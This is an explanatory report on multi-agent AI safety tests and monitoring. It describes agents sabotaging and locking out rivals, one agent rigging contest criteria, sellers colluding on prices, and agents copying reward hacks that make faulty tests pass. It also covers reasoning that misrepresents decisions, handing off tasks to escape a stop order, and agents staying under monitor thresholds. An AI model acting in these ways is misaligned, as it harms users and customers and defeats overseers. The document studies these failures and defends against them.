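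In both programming tasks, more safety meant less business value. Calling the team's choice a failure therefore assumes that the single agent struck the right balance. That assumption is easy to accept for missed sepsis cases, but in other tasks a designer would have to decide on the right balance before the test. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a consulting task, in which the gap was clear for the older Opus 4.1 and smaller for most later models.

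### Long tasks and a simulated town

Most of these tests are short. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, with 3 to 20 agents and up to 55 rounds. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter makes iron bars, and smiths forge weapons. The agents have different skills and can coordinate only through chat.

Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36%, and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. These were small or older models by late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about the best agents available. The comparisons between arrangements are more useful. With Gemini, a single agent holding all the roles and items succeeded 28.6% of the time, and a team that couldn't communicate succeeded 22.9% of the time. Giving that team a plan written by people lowered its success rate to 17.6%, probably because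 the agents couldn't revise the plan when something went wrong.

In AgentWorld, the team beat the single agent, unlike in *Worse Together*. Each agent takes one action per round, so ten agents can do far more in 50 rounds than one can. A fairer test of coordination is to compare the team with one in which a single member sees every message and directs the rest. The directed team succeeded 60% of the time.

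Shu and colleagues also measured what share of actions contributed to success. Gemini's figure was 32%, partly because the measure counts every action in a failed task as useless. In the tasks that Gemini completed, about 61% of actions contributed.

A much larger test had no common task. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated town modelled on a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and ran some of the 762 businesses, and the software accounted for every rupee.

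The researchers compared runs with few tourists and runs with twelve times as many. With more tourists, business revenue was 4.62 times as high, but total wages were only 3% higher, and that increase could be due to chance. Wages therefore fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices. In another set of runs, 20 agents each received 5,000 rupees, and nearly two weeks later they still had 96.7% of the money.

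Each choice may look harmless alone, but together they kept new demand from reaching the workers. The simulation itself might have contributed to the failure, because menu prices stay fixed unless an owner changes them, and owners used the price tool only about 18 times in a two-week run. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but did not test this.

Run length also changed the conclusion about how much agents' wealth rankings shift. The correlation between the starting ranking and the later one was 0.964 after two simulated weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26. Anyone who ran only a two-week test might have concluded that the ranking barely changes. But only four runs lasted 12 weeks and only one lasted 26.

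### Incompatible instructions and hidden information

Agents may also receive orders that can't all be carried out. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each model had 120 four-hour runs.

Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They damaged one another's work, concealed what they were doing and tried to shut one another out. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

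More capable models appear more peaceful in these figures, but the Mythos models often locked out the others before making peace. Greater skill let them use force sooner and more effectively. In real work, the damage could be done before any truce, so a test should record the harm done during a conflict as well as how it ends.

A truce between agents may also fail their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a speed contest between the three versions, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The agent using the language Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. In other runs, agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. This respects all three users better.

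Another of Anthropic's tests required agents to pool what they knew. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while facts each known to only one agent showed which was right. Each model had 400 trials. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

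After talking, most groups were right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. Agents either withheld facts that only they had or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

Trusting every unusual report would cause the opposite failure. In a related test, one agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. The agent could have caught the liar by comparing overlapping reports. A designer who makes agents more trusting or more suspicious should run both tests, because a change that improves results on one may worsen them on the other.

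### Limits of these tests

Simulated users are more passive than real ones. In the computing-budget test, each user sent only an opening message, whereas a real researcher might protest when another agent cancelled a job. Nobody knows how often the tested conflicts occur in ordinary use, so failure rates in these scenarios don't predict failure rates after release.

Srinivasan et al. and Anthropic tested only Claude models, and the agent teams in the recent tests usually consisted of copies of one model. The remedies from these tests might work less well in teams that mix different models. Cost is one reason the tests are limited in this way. One pass through 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios, with separate Opus 5 agents that could send messages, processed about 3.4 billion tokens.

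The agents also learned little during the tests. Melting Pot rules out learning at test time, and most of the language models kept the same weights throughout. In the simulated town, removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but the comparison used only six matched pairs of runs and could have missed a modest effect. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared people and models in a game where partners repeatedly describe pictures to each other. People gradually developed shorter descriptions suited to their partner, but the models didn't. Such tests are therefore of little use for predicting how agents will behave when they keep changing in response to one another. A designer can repeat the test after the agents have built up memories or received new weights, but each result applies only to the agents as they were when tested.

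Agents may also recognise a test and behave differently. Chirra and colleagues checked whether GPT-6 Astra recognised the six Overcooked V2 kitchens by asking it to name them, and it got none right. This makes it less likely that the model had memorised solutions, but an agent can realise that a situation is artificial without having seen it before. A designer can make the test resemble real work and search the agents' reasoning for remarks about being tested, but an agent may not write down what it suspects.

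## Monitoring agents in use and correcting them

Agents keep changing after release, and they encounter partners they were never tested with. Each agent's log may look normal while the group fails, so an operator has to monitor the group as well as its members.

### Warning signs and first responses

| Sign | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Choices or prices swing back and forth | Agents react to the same signal at the same time | Let only some agents update at a time |
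| A shared resource stays full | Each agent gains by asking for more | Limit or charge for each owner's use |
| Many agents make the same error | They share a model, a prompt or a data source | Use more varied agents |
| Prices stay well above cost | Sellers have learned not to undercut one another | Test how they react to a price cut |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes how shopping agents could make a market oscillate. If one insurer lowers its price slightly, a large population of agents switches to it. The insurer responds to the surge by raising its price, and the agents all move on to the next insurer.

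Staggered updates can reduce such swings. Suppose many agents choose between two sellers and prefer whichever has fewer customers. If all the agents reconsider every day, each seller's share alternates between 0% and 100%. If a random tenth of them reconsider each day, each share eventually alternates between 47% and 53%. A developer can likewise send new model weights to a few copies at a time.

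Reid and colleagues suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect, which gives people time to step in. They also expect the delay to reduce the swings, but in this example a one-day delay doubles the swing, to between 45% and 55%. They list delays, rate limits and automatic pauses as options without testing them, so operators should try them in simulation first.

Pausing learning stops a cycle at once, but it also freezes each agent's current behaviour. In matching pennies, this could leave an agent showing heads 90% of the time, which its opponent could exploit. An operator that has saved the agents' past policies could instead switch each agent to the average of its own, which in that game is close to the equilibrium.

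For saturated resources, such as the flooded job queue, the evidence favours limits that apply to everyone. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. An agent that holds back alone only leaves more for the others. Classic research found that resources people share can last if use is monitored, quotas are enforceable and penalties grow with repeated violations.

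A limit should apply to each owner rather than each agent, because one owner can run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. A limit of ten requests per agent would have allowed the average owner about 880 requests.

Operators can detect shared errors statistically. If 100 agents each make a certain mistake 2% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, ten or more will make it on the same task only about once in 29,000 tasks. An operator that sees this should look for a common cause. In one experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler able to compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they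 could have warned one another.

Making the agents more varied is the natural remedy, and the server experiment with different random numbers showed that even a small difference can be enough. When agents fail to act because of diffusion of responsibility, naming one agent and giving it the authority to fix the problem is better supported.

### A pricing game

Some cooperation benefits the agents at the expense of outsiders. Economists study price collusion with the Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices at the same time and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 per item, and 100 customers will each buy one item for up to 20. If both sellers charge 20, they split the customers and earn 500 each. If one charges 19.99, it gets every customer and earns 999, while the other earns nothing. Each seller can increase its profit by undercutting the other until the price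 is within two cents of cost, so competition in a single round leaves almost no profit.

Repetition changes this, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose another round follows with probability γ, and retaliation leaves an undercutter with almost nothing in later rounds. Charging 20 earns a seller an expected total of 500/(1 − γ), while undercutting earns about 999, so high prices can last if γ is at least about 1/2. With n sellers, each gets 1/n of the profit, and the threshold rises to about 1 − 1/n, or 0.875 for eight sellers. While high prices last, customers pay 2,000 in each round instead of about 1,000.

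### Q-learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learners discover such strategies by themselves. Two Q-learners each chose from 15 prices and saw only the prices of the previous round. They had no instruction to collude and no way to communicate. Their products differed somewhat, so a small price cut attracted only some of the rival's customers. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

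(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and a gain of 100% means full collusion. In the Bertrand example, where competitive profit is almost zero, sellers earning 425 each would have a gain of about 85%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. At one typical setting, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

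High profits don't prove collusion, because sellers may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished and then forced one seller to cut its price for one round. The other seller cut its price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The retaliation made the first cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers dropped their prices even further, which fits a punishment but not a drift back to the old price.

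Two control experiments support this reading. Sellers without memory, which can't retaliate, priced almost competitively. When sellers gave little weight to future profit (a discount factor of 0.35), the gain fell to 16%, and rounding in the list of available prices could account for most of that.

One objection is that learning was very slow. At middling settings, the sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take over a year and a half at one price change per minute. But they began raising prices much earlier, and a firm could train its software in simulation before using it. Another objection is that the results may not hold for other algorithms. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), later work found that whether prices end up competitive depends on the algorithm's design, particularly on whether it also learns from what it would have earned at other prices.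 Most of these studies also cover only two sellers, and collusion is harder with more.

### German fuel stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied prices at every fuel station in Germany from 2016 to 2018, as pricing software became widely available. Stations don't announce that they use such software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks, as happened at about 30% of stations. Well-run stations might be more likely to adopt the software and also earn more, so the researchers based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

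In areas with two stations, margins rose by about 38% if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did. Average prices rose by 4 cents per litre, or about €2 for a 50-litre tank. Margins didn't change significantly at stations with no local competitor. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too. In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

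The timing also fits learned collusion. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, so a review in the first few months would have found nothing wrong. Stations in these areas became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

Still, the study can't show what the software was doing. Separate algorithms may have learned to retaliate and not to undercut each other. Another possibility is that competing stations followed similar pricing rules from one company, since Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from the same supplier, a2i Systems. Customers would pay the higher price either way, but a regulator would need to investigate the supplier if the rules came from one company, and the stations' own algorithms if they had learned separately.

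### Language-model sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits Fish and colleagues with the first experiments on whether language-model sellers collude without being told to, and Reid and colleagues cite these experiments as showing that they can. Firms can also collude by dividing up markets, which a monitor that looks only for similar prices would miss. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulations in which language-model firms with lasting memory did this for several goods without communicating directly.

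Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents that had the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. In the first round, one argued that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin and offered to coordinate who served which customers. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

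The agreements on minimum prices are unmistakable collusion. The result without a private channel is weaker evidence of collusion, because identical sellers also charge the same price under full competition. Anthropic regards this result as collusion too, but did not report how high the prices were or how the agents reacted when one undercut the rest.

### Telling collusion from competition

The most informative test is a price cut by one seller, either forced in a simulation or observed in the market.

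| | Competition | High prices by mistake | Learned collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect on the seller that cuts | No gain | Higher profit | Higher profit |
| Rivals' response | No need to punish | No systematic punishment | Lower prices for a few rounds |
| Prices afterwards | Near the competitive level | No reliable return to the old price | Back to the old high level |
| Effect of removing the agents' memory | Little change | Prices stay high | Prices fall |

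Retaliation is harder to identify in a real market, because a change in costs or demand can look like it. Comparisons between markets help, as they did in Germany. An analyst can also compare what follows price cuts with what follows price increases, because a change in costs should affect both.

Reading the agents' reasoning can usefully supplement other monitoring but not replace it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The model that colluded most was open about its intent to cooperate, but its explanations misrepresented how it reached its decisions. The model whose explanations best matched its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level. An accurate account of each decision may therefore contain nothing a reviewer would recognise as a plan to collude.

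When a marketplace finds collusion, removing private channels is sensible, but Anthropic's experiment suggests it may not be enough. Pausing learning does not help at this stage, because the Q-learners in the simulations kept retaliating after their strategies had stopped changing. The operator would have to restore earlier versions of the agents or replace them.

Using more varied agents can make collusion harder, depending on how they differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. In the Bertrand example, a seller with a γ of 0.4 values its half of the high-price market at 500/0.6, or 833, so it prefers to undercut for 999 however patient its rival is. Differences in cost had a much smaller effect in simulations by Calvano and colleagues, where the profit gain fell only from 85% to 71% when one seller's cost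 was a quarter of the other's.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without gaining any market power. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

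Most of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members without it.

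Vaid then tried several ways to stop the spread. The results below come from three experiments, so the fairest comparisons are between the first two rows and between the last two.

| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
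| An accepted cheat and a warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could copy them. Warnings worked best when they came before acceptance and when there was more than one. When agents could see one unmarked cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. A warning placed in the record beside an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

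To see how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. The software didn't mark any work as accepted. After one planted agent cheated, the share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The share stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

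The evidence that exposure causes cheating is strong, because these are controlled experiments that often changed only one feature at a time. An accepted cheat seems to act partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of how to pass. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task had a test that honest code couldn't pass. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

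Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, however, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting a new conversation may therefore be an easy precaution. Vaid also recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might help too, but nobody has tested that yet.

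### Safe agents in unsafe groups

An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would rarely have seen it cheat. In the 2026 essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, argues more generally that a group may lack the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. For example, if every agent stops when a person tells it to but first hands its unfinished task to another agent, the task continues even though each agent obeys. A harmful project can also consist of steps that each look harmless to the agent carrying them out.

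In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have worked separately coordinated an attack on another company, and some cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Anderson also concludes from this case that a model can misbehave in a particular situation even if it doesn't secretly pursue the same bad goal everywhere, as the models in many safety arguments do. If thousands of copies meet that situation together, they may all misbehave at once. He therefore recommends that the model monitoring a group differ from the models in it, and ideally come from another model family.

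Anderson acknowledges that the incident doesn't show how strongly the agents influenced one another. The agents that found the others may already have been looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the evaluation. Vaid's experiments are better evidence of this influence, although they involve a much milder offence. Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to develop more ambitious goals than their members. This is more speculative, and he calls the evidence from the incident mixed because the group kept to its original, limited aim.

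Agents trained to hold to their own goals are less likely than deferential ones to join in a group's misconduct, but they may be harder for people to correct and quicker to fight over a shared resource.

### When the agents have different owners

Most of these responses require someone with the power to carry them out. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much governance the agents share.

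| Situation | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Change, pause or replace any agent |
| Several organisations share a platform and its rules | Each owner and the platform | Owners control their own agents, while the platform can monitor the group, set limits and suspend members |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Each owner, and voluntary groups that set standards | Owners can restrict or withdraw their own agents, but nobody can pause the whole group |

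A company may not realize that its system includes agents it doesn't control. For example, a customer may send an agent to a service desk that the company built for people.

On a shared platform, each owner sees only its own side of a transaction. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent that orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. Both logs look correct. To find such faults, the owners need a common vocabulary and records they can combine, with each owner digitally signing the record of its own agents' actions. The platform also needs data from all the owners to detect patterns such as synchronised price changes.

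Collusion is the hardest case because the agents' owners profit from it and so have little reason to look for it. Reid and colleagues therefore want the platform's rules to require monitoring of every participant. This may not be enough if the platform takes a percentage of each sale, since it then also gains from higher prices. A public regulator doesn't have that conflict, but Calvano and colleagues point out that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements. Sellers whose software learned to retaliate without communicating may not have made one.

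Platforms can also set automatic pauses that start when, for example, total use of a resource passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the exact trigger secret, because agents that know it could stay just below it. On the open internet, an owner has to build such limits into its own agents. The owner can cap their spending and rate of actions, and decide before release what behaviour by other agents should make its own agents withdraw.
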